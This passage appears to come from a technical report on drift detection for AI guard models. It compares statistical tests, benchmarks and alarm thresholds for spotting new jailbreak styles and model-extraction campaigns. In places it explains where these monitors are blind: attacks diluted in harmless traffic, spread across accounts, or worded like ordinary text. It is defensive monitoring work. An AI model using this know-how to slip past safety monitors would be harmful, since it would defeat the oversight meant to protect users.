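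Tests on guard models often mix little harmless traffic in with the harmful prompts, which can make batch detectors look much faster. With a window of 100, Leong's KS detector raised its alarms after about 40 requests on average, but the new traffic was mostly harmful prompts and the reference was harmless.

### A batch detector for model extraction

A detector for another kind of misuse shows the effect of dilution on real text. In model extraction, somebody sends a language model many queries and trains a copy on its replies. The individual queries often look ordinary, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whole windows of traffic with MMD. Their method needs no examples of attacks:

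1. Convert past harmless queries into embeddings.
2. Compare 1,000 random pairs of harmless batches, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting MMD² values.
3. Compare each new window with 20 harmless batches and take the average MMD².
4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and harmless traffic, with 1,500 queries per window. It raised false alarms on only 0.3% of harmless windows, although one might expect 5% from a 95th-percentile threshold. The rate is probably lower because the detector averages 20 comparisons, and that average varies much less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

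| Share of the window from the attack | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector worked much better on larger windows. On five of the combinations, with attacks making up 5% of traffic, it caught 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500.

MMD² shrinks in proportion to *m*², and its random variation is inversely proportional to the window size, so the window needed grows with 1/*m*², as it does for the KS test. If 1,500 queries are barely enough for a share of 5%, a share of 0.005% would require about 1.5 billion. This rough extrapolation is of the same order as the KS result, even though the two tests use different information.

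Batch tests are better suited to detecting extraction than jailbreaks. An extraction campaign needs thousands of queries, which may make up most of the traffic from an account or group of accounts, while a jailbreak can do harm with a single request.

### Splitting the stream before testing

The operator can reduce dilution by testing a part of the stream where new attacks would be more common, such as a harm category, a language, a group of accounts or all requests above a certain score.

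Running the same test on a single harm category can cut the illustrative service's wait from years to days. Suppose a separate topic classifier assigns 5,000 of the service's daily requests to one category, which contains the 50 new attacks and previously contained the 50 they replaced. The mixing rate within this slice is 1% instead of 0.005%. In the best case, the KS test needs (1.36/0.01)², or about 18,500 requests from the slice, which is less than four days of traffic. At the guard model's cut-off, the change is 39 in 5,000, and the test needs about 30,400 requests, or six days of traffic.

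Counting flags in that category would reveal the change on the first day. But if the new attacks came on top of the old ones, flags would rise by only one standard deviation. The KS test on scores would not help much, because the 40 missed attacks would score like harmless requests. A test on embeddings could still detect their unusual wording. The results of Liu and colleagues, scaled to this case, suggest that MMD would need roughly 37,500 requests from the slice, or a little over a week of traffic.

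The slice must contain the attacks to be useful. Keeping only requests that the guard model scores highly gives the smallest stream, but the model flags just 10 of the 50 new attacks, so the slice would miss the 40 that matter most. Selecting requests with a topic or language classifier independent of the guard model is safer, although a jailbreak that hides its subject may fool that classifier too. Slicing by account works when a few accounts send most of the attacks, but not when thousands of users each try a popular prompt once.

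More slices also mean more tests. If an operator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the level by 20 keeps that probability below 5% but raises the KS constant from 1.36 to 1.83, so each category needs about 80% more requests to detect the same change. This increase is small compared with the 40,000-fold reduction in requests needed when *m* rises from 0.005% to 1%.

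### Tests that search for the change

An operator may not know in advance which slice of requests will contain the next attack, so adaptive tests search for a region in which recent requests have become unusually common. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies such a test to a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The test needs a reference batch that contains no attacks, but it doesn't need labeled examples of attacks. It returns an anomaly score for the recent batch and the features that produced the score, so a reviewer can see what the unusual prompts have in common.

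The test was developed because attackers can refine a jailbreak over many attempts until it passes even strong classifiers that inspect one prompt at a time. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and prompts with an elaborate framing, or "scaffold". The features for the two groups pointed in nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states, which contradicts the simple picture that a single direction determines whether a model refuses.

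The same two groups also appear in harmless prompts, so the features describe how a prompt is constructed, not necessarily whether it is harmful. If a popular writing guide taught users to give elaborate instructions, the scaffold feature might become more common and cause an alarm without any attack.

SPARKER, a test by Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, illustrates how an adaptive test can find a small change and show where it is. It estimates a function *f*(*x*), the logarithm of how much more common items like *x* are in the new batch than in the reference. The function is a sum of a few bell-shaped bumps, usually five, and training proceeds in stages:

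1. The bumps start out wide, so each one responds to much of the data.
2. Training moves them towards places where the new batch has more items than the reference. The bumps compete, which discourages them from all settling in the same place.
3. The bumps gradually narrow and home in on small regions.
4. The test calculates *T* = 2[Σ_new *f*(*x*) − *c* Σ_ref (*e*^*f*(*x*) − 1)], where *c* corrects for the different batch sizes. A large *T* means that the two batches differ.

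SPARKER does this at several widths and combines the results. It then repeats the whole procedure on batches without anomalies (300 in the experiments) to measure how large the result becomes by chance. This step is essential because a flexible search will always find some region that looks unusual. Adding more bumps makes these chance patterns easier to fit, so a real signal has to be stronger to stand out.

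In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues asked Llama 3 to write lines in the style of Dante's *Divine Comedy* and mixed them with real ones in batches of 1,000. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean batches, SPARKER detected nearly all batches in which 5% of lines were artificial. The other tests, including MMD, detected at most a fifth as many. Two of the bumps ended up on repeated openings, such as "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never occurs in the poem. For a guard model, a similar result could point reviewers to a shared jailbreak template.

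In terms of the earlier formula, SPARKER searches for a region with a small *q* that still contains the new requests. It automates slicing but still needs enough examples. A share of 5% is a thousand times the mixing rate in the illustrative service, where only one in 20 random batches of 1,000 requests would contain a new attack. An adaptive test therefore also benefits from a filtered stream.

### Frozen, rolling and seasonal references

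A frozen reference stays the same until the operator replaces it, so slow changes accumulate and eventually become visible. A rolling reference, such as the previous week, follows ordinary changes in traffic but can hide gradual drift. Suppose a new style's share of a slice grows by 0.1 percentage points a week. The difference from the previous week is at most 0.1 percentage points, which the KS test needs about 1.8 million requests to detect. The difference from a frozen reference reaches 1 percentage point after ten weeks, and 18,500 requests are enough to detect it.

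A detector with a seasonal reference compares requests from similar periods, such as this exam period and the last one. This prevents alarms about predictable changes but requires older data. A 30-day deletion rule like Anthropic's would make last year's texts unavailable. An operator could still compare scores or the share of requests in each group if the rule allowed keeping those figures.

| Method | Reference it needs | Frozen | Rolling | Seasonal |
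|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | Scores | Reveals slow drift, but a lasting harmless change keeps causing alarms | Reveals sudden changes; KSWIN works this way | Works if the guard model hasn't changed |
| PSI | One share per group | As for KS; groups may become very uneven | A short reference may leave groups empty | Needs only a few stored numbers per season |
| MMD | Embeddings | Reveals slow changes in wording or subject, harmful or not | Absorbs new subjects, including attacks | Needs embeddings from the same embedding model |
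| Classifier | Texts or embeddings | Becomes easier to tell old from new every month, as names and events change | Limits this effect; D3 works this way | Removes seasonal subjects, but not a year of other changes |
| STUDD | A trained student model | Keeps comparing traffic with the student's training data | Retraining the student absorbs the change | Needs training data from the relevant season |

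Attack queries that enter the reference can make a detector miss attacks and flag clean traffic. Liu and colleagues added extraction queries to the supposedly harmless reference and recalculated the threshold. When these queries made up 1% of the reference, the detector caught 31.0% of windows with a 5% attack rate, down from 59.7%. When they made up 5%, it caught only 0.3% of those windows and raised false alarms on 62.7% of clean ones, because the windows with attacks now resembled the reference and clean traffic looked abnormal. A rolling reference carries this risk at every update, so an operator who uses one should also keep an older, checked copy.

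Ordinary traffic can change enough to cause false alarms even when the reference is clean. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested a version of the MMD detector on weekly WildChat traffic, using the four preceding weeks as the reference. The threshold was meant to allow false alarms in 1% of attack-free weeks, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The detector caught 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics questions, but only 1% of those that used a broad mix of generated instructions.

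The false alarm rate in the tests by Liu and colleagues was probably much lower because they drew their harmless windows from the same datasets as the reference, so the two differed only by chance. Real weeks also differ because users act together, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Drawing individual queries at random breaks up these groups and makes normal traffic look steadier than it is. Khilar recommends setting thresholds by comparing each whole past week with the weeks before it. In the development tests, this kept one specialised detector's false alarm rate at 0.7%, but MMD and the other detectors still exceeded their target.

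## How the detectors perform on benchmark data streams

Most comparisons of drift detectors use streams of numerical records, such as electricity prices or sensor readings, rather than text. Researchers need to know when the data changed to score a detector, but real records seldom include that, so they usually add the change themselves. In these tests, even the best detectors often raise false alarms, and the ranking of detectors can reverse when they monitor a different classifier.

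### Fourteen detectors on seven datasets

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest types and gas sensor readings. Each trial had four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset, which removes any drift it already contained.
2. Choose a random point in the second half of the stream and change the data after it, either all at once or over 500 to 2,500 items.
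3. Have a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one item at a time, classify each item and then train on the correct label.
4. Count an alarm as correct if it comes after the change begins and within 500 to 2,500 items of its end. Any other alarm is false.

The evaluation included 50 trials for each kind of change on each dataset, and each detector's settings were chosen using the other six datasets. The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of changes detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector ABCD(X) monitors only the input features.

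| Detector | One class relabeled | One class made rarer | Features reordered | Items with high values of one feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| EWMA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
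| STUDD (no labels) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| ABCD(X) (no labels) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors, while Page–Hinkley and EWMA ranked near the bottom in almost every test. But SEED and STEPD also scored low, and gradual changes were even harder to detect. When one class gradually became rarer, SEED detected 27% of the changes, and only 13% of its alarms were correct. GMA, a variant of EWMA, detected at least 97% of changes of every kind, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct.

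ABCD(X) detected almost every reordering of the features but none of the relabelings. It could not have detected the relabelings because they leave the inputs unchanged, as happens when an operator rewrites the rules for what a guard model should block. But ABCD(X) also failed to detect when one class became rarer, which does change the mix of inputs, so a detector without labels can miss a change even when the inputs contain evidence of it.

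### The monitored classifier affects the ranking

DDM and similar detectors receive only a classifier's errors, so replacing the classifier changes their input. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) measured this effect on a synthetic stream with gradual drift. DDM averaged 238,456 items between false alarms with a Naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree. On a score that also counts delays and missed changes, DDM was the best of three detectors with Naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree. The gap between the two averages is so wide that it is hard to dismiss, although the larger one may be based on very few alarms.

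Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 streams, using one simple classifier in nine configurations. Gradual drift was again harder to detect, and no detector was best on every measure. SEED was fast but relatively prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley was slow but raised few false alarms, and its overall score was competitive, which is hard to reconcile with its place near the bottom of the other benchmark. Differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy, including the classifier, the treatment of repeated alarms and the settings, which Iovine and colleagues left at their defaults.

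In one of Cerqueira and colleagues' additional tests, on relabeled electricity data, Page–Hinkley had an F1 of 0.02 when it monitored a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 when it monitored OzaBoost, an ensemble of classifiers. This difference casts doubt on their suggestion that Page–Hinkley has "fundamental limitations", which they made because it still performed poorly after tuning.

A detector can miss drift when the classifier learns too quickly. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested Page–Hinkley on simulated financial data with an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces trees that have become inaccurate. Page–Hinkley detected none of 1,080 changes with this forest, but detected 913 with a non-adaptive version. The adaptive forest learned the new pattern so fast that its error rate returned to normal before the running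 sum reached the threshold.

This can make larger changes harder to detect. In another experiment with the adaptive forest, a CUSUM detector caught 92% of changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. ADWIN, which compares averages instead of accumulating deviations, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the financial data even with the adaptive forest.

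A guard model normally stays fixed between updates, so a rise in its miss rate lasts until somebody retrains it. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley may therefore do better on guard models than in the two benchmarks, where the classifiers learned from every item. Frequent retraining would reduce this advantage. CUSUM takes about 12 days to detect the new jailbreak style in the illustrative service, so if weekly retraining brought the miss rate back to 2%, the sum would usually fall before it triggered an alarm.

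### Alarms on unchanged data

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on how many false alarms the tester allows. Oda applied a strict standard, looking for settings at which each detector raised no alarms on unchanging streams and then testing those settings on streams that changed. DDM and EDDM had no such setting in the range Oda tried. Page–Hinkley had one, but at that setting it missed every change in SEA, a synthetic stream in which the label depends on whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a limit. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA changes. D3, which compares only inputs, raised no false alarms but missed every change in the labeling rule.

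Oda's own detector, which uses both inputs and labels, had no false alarms and no misses in 40 runs, ten for each of four kinds of stream. With so few runs, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%. Page–Hinkley at its default settings raised false alarms in 13% of runs and missed 5% of changes, which many operators would accept.

Batch tests without labels can raise false alarms just as often. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared daily batches from an unchanging census dataset with a fixed reference over 30 simulated days. At the common threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days with 100 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200.

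In an earlier study, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) concluded that the detectors they tested were "not fully reliable" as alarms. Their classifiers stayed fixed after training, so the setup is closer to that of a guard model than most benchmarks are. On sudden drift in three synthetic datasets, ADWIN detected every change in the first batch that contained it and raised no false alarms. When the change took 10,000 items or more, the false positive rate of detectors that monitor errors rose as high as 100%. Each stream had only two batches before the change, so a rate of 100% means that a detector raised an alarm on both.

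On electricity data, DDM's false alarms also depended on the classifier it monitored. It raised none with Naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree or AdaBoost, but flagged every batch before the change with XGBoost or LightGBM.

On flight records, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used Monday and Tuesday as the reference and treated the start of the weekend pattern on Friday as the drift. Nearly every detector that caught Friday's change had also raised alarms on Wednesday and Thursday, which the researchers counted as false. But Wednesday's flights may differ from those on Monday and Tuesday, in which case the detectors found a real change other than the one the researchers had chosen.

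### The window dilemma

This ambiguity is central to the argument in *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) that drift detection is ill-posed. Detectors compare samples from two periods, so what counts as drift depends on where those periods begin and end. In the paper's example, the mean of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10. Wherever an analyst splits this record in two, the averages of the two parts differ by only about 5, so they cannot match both the starting and ending values.

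They also object that operators can rarely verify an alarm, because nobody recorded when the changes happened. Researchers often retrain the classifier after an alarm and treat better accuracy as evidence that the alarm was right. But training on recent data may help whether or not anything changed, so a detector that raises alarms constantly can look good simply because it causes frequent retraining.

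Gower-Winter and colleagues tested whether detectors are needed at all. On 11 streams of real data, they compared classifiers that use drift detectors with ordinary random forests retrained on a schedule, usually every 50 items. The adaptive random forest had the best median rank when it could learn from each label immediately. When it received labels on the same schedule as the ordinary forests, an ordinary forest retrained on all past data beat it on eight of the 11 streams.

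Schedules did less well with simpler classifiers. Resetting Naive Bayes at fixed intervals gave a better median rank than DDM or ADWIN, but a worse one than the better version of D3. On a stream of insect sensor data with sudden changes, scheduled resets reached 54% accuracy, compared with 63% for ADWIN. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between a schedule and a detector.

These results concern how to keep a classifier accurate when every item soon receives a correct label. A guard-model operator has few labels and needs to know when to collect more, and from which requests. If the operator of the illustrative service labeled 1,000 random requests a day for a week, the sample would contain about seven harmful requests and, on average, a third of one request in the new style, so the guard model would learn almost nothing about that style from scheduled retraining alone.

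Accuracy after retraining is also a poor measure of whether a detector gives good warnings. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) simulated a detector that raised alarms at random and rebuilt the classifier after each one. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes but also with more false alarms, which matter to an operator whose staff must investigate each alarm. Komorniczak also cites a 2017 study by Albert Bifet, in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than every drift detector tested.

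Detection can also save labels by showing when retraining is unnecessary. In one of Oda's experiments, the inputs changed but the correct labels for given inputs did not. Retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Oda's detector identified that only the inputs had changed, so its policy was to keep the existing classifier and use no labels.

Alarms are easier to verify for a guard model, because the operator does not need to establish exactly when the distribution changed. Reviewers can read the requests behind an alarm and check whether the guard model is missing harmful ones. The result still depends on the comparison window, because a detector may find drift when it compares requests with a fixed reference set but not when it compares the same requests with last week's traffic.

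Scheduled retraining is still a serious alternative for slow drift, as Piet and colleagues showed with weekly updates for variations on known jailbreaks. But even Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a role for detectors, which they want to identify where and how data changed. That information would also help a guard-model operator choose which requests to read.

### From benchmark streams to guard models

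Changes in benchmark streams are much larger than those a new jailbreak style usually causes at first. According to Minato and colleagues, the sudden changes in SEA raise a classifier's error rate by 8.5 to 21 percentage points. In the illustrative service, the miss rate rises by 3.9 points and the overall error rate by only 0.004 points. Even the gradual changes that Cerqueira and colleagues created affected the whole stream within 2,500 items. A random sample of 2,500 requests to the illustrative service would have only about a one-in-eight chance of containing a new-style attack.

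The rarer class also makes up a far larger share of the benchmarks than of the illustrative service's traffic, where harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. In the synthetic data used by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, the detectors found drift only when the larger class was at most twice the size of the smaller, although some succeeded at about six to one on the electricity data. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes drift detection without labels when some groups of items are much smaller than others. In its "relatively extreme" test, the largest group is 15 times the size of the smallest.

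Fraud detection is a closer comparison because fraud, like harmful requests, is rare. On three streams of bank account applications, Minato and colleagues found almost no change in the overall error rate. Page–Hinkley's F1 was at most 0.11 and ADWIN's was zero.

The need for labels also makes the rankings harder to use. SEED and STEPD received the correct label for every item immediately, so their success is weak evidence of how they would perform on unlabeled traffic. An operator could run them on requests that staff already review, such as those on which two classifiers disagree, but those reviews would take time and cover only part of the traffic.

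Shuffling probably makes the benchmarks underestimate false alarms, since it removes the kind of natural week-to-week variation that caused so many in Khilar's test. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on the service's own past traffic, in its original order and with the guard model in use.

On text, a detector's performance depends on how the operator turns words into numbers. The label-free detectors tested by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues often failed on data made up mostly of zeros, as word counts are. Embeddings avoid this, but a test across hundreds of dimensions may miss a change confined to a few. Singh's results show this problem with only 14 features. When the ages in the census data shifted by up to 20 years, KS tests on individual features raised alarms on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD across all the features detected almost nothing at its default settings.

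Adaptive methods try to find the relevant direction as text arrives. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat detection as a series of bets:

1. The detector uses past texts to guess how the stream may have changed, for example that a certain topic has become more common.
2. It bets that the next text will fit this guess better than a set of normal texts does on average.
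3. It gains if the bet is right and loses if it is wrong.
4. It raises an alarm when its accumulated winnings pass a threshold.

A detector must make each guess before it sees the next text, so revising its guesses gives it no advantage on unchanged traffic. On three real datasets of text or images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive detectors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. The method needs no labels, but its guarantee assumes that texts are independent and becomes exact only as the set of normal texts grows. Requests to a public service are not independent, because people copy prompts from one another.

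A test on scam conversations comes closer to a guard model's task. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) describes a detector that looks for the point where a dialogue changes course. With normal messages as the reference, it flagged 93% of the 316 dialogues that contained such a change, but also 35% of the 84 that did not. With earlier messages from the same dialogue as the reference, it wrongly flagged 99% of the unchanged dialogues. Replacing word-based features with embeddings raised the detector's balanced score from 0.58 to 0.72.

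The scammers in those dialogues were not trying to evade the drift detector. In the other benchmarks, the changes came from a random procedure, a market or the weather. An attacker can choose how many requests to send, spread them over many accounts and imitate ordinary text, so a detector's recall on a benchmark does not guarantee that it will catch any minimum share of attacks.

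## Setting the alarm threshold and its false alarm cost

A lower threshold makes a drift detector faster but causes more false alarms. The average run length is the mean time a detector runs on unchanged traffic before it raises a false alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of this number, so an average run length of 365 days means about one false alarm a year. The average detection delay is the mean time between the start of a change and the first alarm.

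If CUSUM's average run length between false alarms is a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% in the first month and 63% in the first year, because false alarms come at a nearly constant rate.

### How much delay a quieter detector costs

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing detectors with the same average run length by their worst-case delay. This is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful data. Lorden proved that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012).

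Both proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. If daily flags in the example service fall by exactly 0.88 standard deviations, the optimal allowance *k* is 0.44. No other detector using the same daily count can then have a shorter worst-case delay without raising more false alarms. An operator who wants an earlier warning has to accept more false alarms or find a better signal.

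Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation that Siegmund published in 1985 to calculate both averages:

average time to an alarm = (*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166

Here *h* is the threshold and Δ is the average daily change in the sum, ignoring the reset at zero. On unchanged traffic, Δ is −0.44, and the formula gives the average run length. After the new jailbreak style arrives, Δ is 0.88 − 0.44 = 0.44, and the formula gives the average delay. The 1.166 corrects for the sum jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it.

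| Average time between false alarms | Threshold *h* | Average delay | Extra misses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.9 | 4.6 days | 181 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 7.0 days | 272 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 10.3 days | 403 |
| 10 years | 7.1 | 16.2 days | 631 |

The threshold of 5 used earlier corresponds to one false alarm in about 19 months and a delay of 11.4 days.

A tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about six days of delay. Xie and colleagues show that when false alarms are rare, the best possible delay is approximately the logarithm of the average run length divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the average evidence per observation. For a normally distributed count, this divergence is half the squared shift, or 0.88²/2 = 0.39 a day. The rule is more accurate for the growth in delay than for the delay itself. For one false alarm a year, it gives 15 days instead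 of 10.

Ordinary variation in traffic has a much larger effect. Suppose weekends, holidays and news events make the daily flag count vary three times as much as it would from Poisson noise alone. The same fall of 39 flags is then only 0.29 standard deviations. If the operator adjusts *k* to match and still allows one false alarm a year, the average delay rises from 10 days to 47, and about 1,800 extra harmful requests get through. An operator who doesn't notice the extra variation and keeps the original settings would get a false alarm about every nine days.

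These figures are for a single sum that detects falls. Adding a second sum to detect rises doubles the number of false alarms if both have the same average run length. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each sum needs an average run length of two years, which lengthens the delay from 10 days to 12.

### Repeated checks

An operator who repeats an ordinary significance test has to account for the number of checks when setting the alarm threshold. A test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time it runs on unchanged traffic. Twenty monitors checked every hour run 480 tests a day, so they produce an average of 4.8 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a month, each test needs a level of 1 in 14,400, or about 0.00007.

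The average of 4.8 holds even if the tests are related, but the alarms may then come in bursts. If each test covers the past week's requests, an unusual batch stays in the window for seven days and can set off the alarm again every hour.

In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li measured how repeated checks affect false alarms in a related problem: detecting changes in a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Li had the judge repeatedly score items with fixed human labels. A common test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, even though each stream contained only about 240 scores.

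Default thresholds can be just as bad. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran several detectors with a software library's default settings on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 items before any change. Page–Hinkley raised a false alarm on 99.6% of them, KSWIN on 97.1% and ADWIN on 0.9%. But in the benchmark by Iovine and colleagues, Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms at its default settings. Page–Hinkley's threshold is in the units of the data, so a default that suits one stream may be far too low for another. ADWIN's low rate applies to streams of 2,500 items, and Farran points out that its guarantee covers a single window, so false alarms can accumulate as the stream grows.

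A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable when traffic volume changes. In Singh's census experiment, the same PSI threshold raised false alarms on all 30 days without drift at 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days at 200 records, and on none at 300. A service that applied the same threshold to each language would get constant false alarms from the languages with the least traffic.

### Bonferroni corrections

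The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. It works however the tests are related, provided each test's stated false alarm rate is accurate. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict but assumes the tests are independent. For 20 tests and a total false alarm chance of 5%, Bonferroni allows 0.25% per test and Šidák allows 0.256%, so the choice hardly matters.

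The amount of data required grows slowly as the significance level gets stricter. In the illustrative service's harm category with 5,000 requests a day, the KS test needs at least 5.3 days of traffic to detect a 1% change at the 1% level, and at least 10.3 days at the 0.007% level. CUSUM's detection delay also grows slowly as the false alarm limit tightens. If twenty CUSUM monitors are allowed one false alarm a year between them, each needs an average run length of 20 years, which raises the delay from 10 days to 18.

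Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and a third test, but the study's tables show identical false alarm counts with and without the correction at every batch size. The stated corrected level is also wrong: it is given as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by the 14 features is 0.0036. The uncorrected tests already raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30, so a correction could have removed few false alarms.

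The Bonferroni correction is too strict when consecutive tests use mostly the same requests. If a window of 10,000 requests raises no alarm, it is unlikely to raise one after a single request has changed. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that a detector with such overlapping windows can run far longer between false alarms than its operator intended, often by orders of magnitude. The detector also takes much longer to detect real changes.

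### Thresholds simulated on unchanged traffic

Cobb and colleagues solve this by simulating the detector's whole run instead of treating each check separately:

1. Hold back some of the reference data and play it through the detector as if it were new traffic. Repeat this many times with different random selections.
2. At the first check, set the threshold so that the desired share of simulated streams raises an alarm.
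3. Remove those streams, then set the threshold for the next check in the same way.
4. Continue until every request in the first window has been replaced. After that, the threshold stays constant.

False alarms then occur at a known, constant rate. The method works with any measure of difference, including MMD, but it requires independent requests and a large reference dataset.

Leong used a simpler simulation for KS tests on safety classifiers and set the threshold from the highest values in 50 unchanged streams. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. Chance alone could explain this difference, because only two of the 50 streams lie above a 97th-percentile threshold. The true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12% even if the streams were independent, and Leong's overlapped. With 1,000 independent streams, the range would narrow to about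 2% to 4%.

More simulations do not help if the reference data differ from real traffic. Leong tested this with 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. With a threshold set on more uniform prompts, the KS detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

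This experiment used only one classifier. It probably understates the problem because Leong removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. A real service would have to keep such requests in its stream. The remaining creative writing prompts all had low scores but were still the main cause of the extra false alarms.

Leong got contradictory results for CUSUM. Mixed traffic raised its false alarm rate to almost 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not find the reason and makes no claim about how CUSUM handles mixed traffic, so operators should test CUSUM on their own traffic before relying on the delays calculated above.

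Even representative requests can produce a misleading threshold if the simulation shuffles them, because, as Khilar found, real weeks differ from one another more than random samples do. Resampling whole weeks avoids this problem but requires many past weeks. One year of history provides only 52, and some may contain attacks that nobody noticed.

### Tests that remain valid at every check

Another family of methods allows an operator to check as often as desired without a correction. These methods treat monitoring as gambling, like the betting detector by Zhou and colleagues. The detector starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation before seeing it:

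*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(*x*ₜ − μ₀))

*W*ₜ is the wealth after observation *t*, μ₀ is the normal mean, and λₜ is the size and direction of the bet. The detector must choose λₜ using only past data and keep it small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If the mean is still μ₀, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at one. If the mean has changed, a good betting strategy increases the wealth.

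Ville's inequality gives the alarm threshold. In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that a detector that raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. This limit holds however long the detector runs and however often someone checks it.

The operator must know the normal mean but usually has only an estimate. Leong simulated a betting test with a 5% false alarm limit on streams of 500 scores. Its false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true mean, but as high as 4.5% when the mean was estimated from a sample of 500 scores. A sample of 2,000 reduced the maximum to 2.2%. These rates are within the limit, but the streams were short. If a test runs long enough, the error in the estimate can accumulate until it triggers an alarm about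 traffic that hasn't changed.

Conformal martingales do not need a known mean because they bet on ranks. The detector ranks each new score among the earlier scores. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank. A run of unusually high or low ranks is therefore evidence of change. Farran's version raised false alarms on 3.8% of unchanged streams, within its 5% limit.

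If the detector doesn't find a change quickly, the evidence for it weakens. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that scores from after the change enter the pool used for ranking, so later scores of the same kind begin to look normal. A new jailbreak style that spreads slowly could become part of that pool before it triggers an alarm.

A lifetime guarantee also makes late changes harder to detect. Farran's method divides its starting money among all the days on which a change might begin, with less for later days. With a 5% limit, a bet that starts on day 365 has to multiply its stake by about 2.7 million. In the illustrative service, even an ideal bet on the daily flag count would take roughly 38 days to do this, while CUSUM set to one false alarm a year would detect the change in 10 days. The extra four weeks are due to a much stronger guarantee, which most operators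 do not need.

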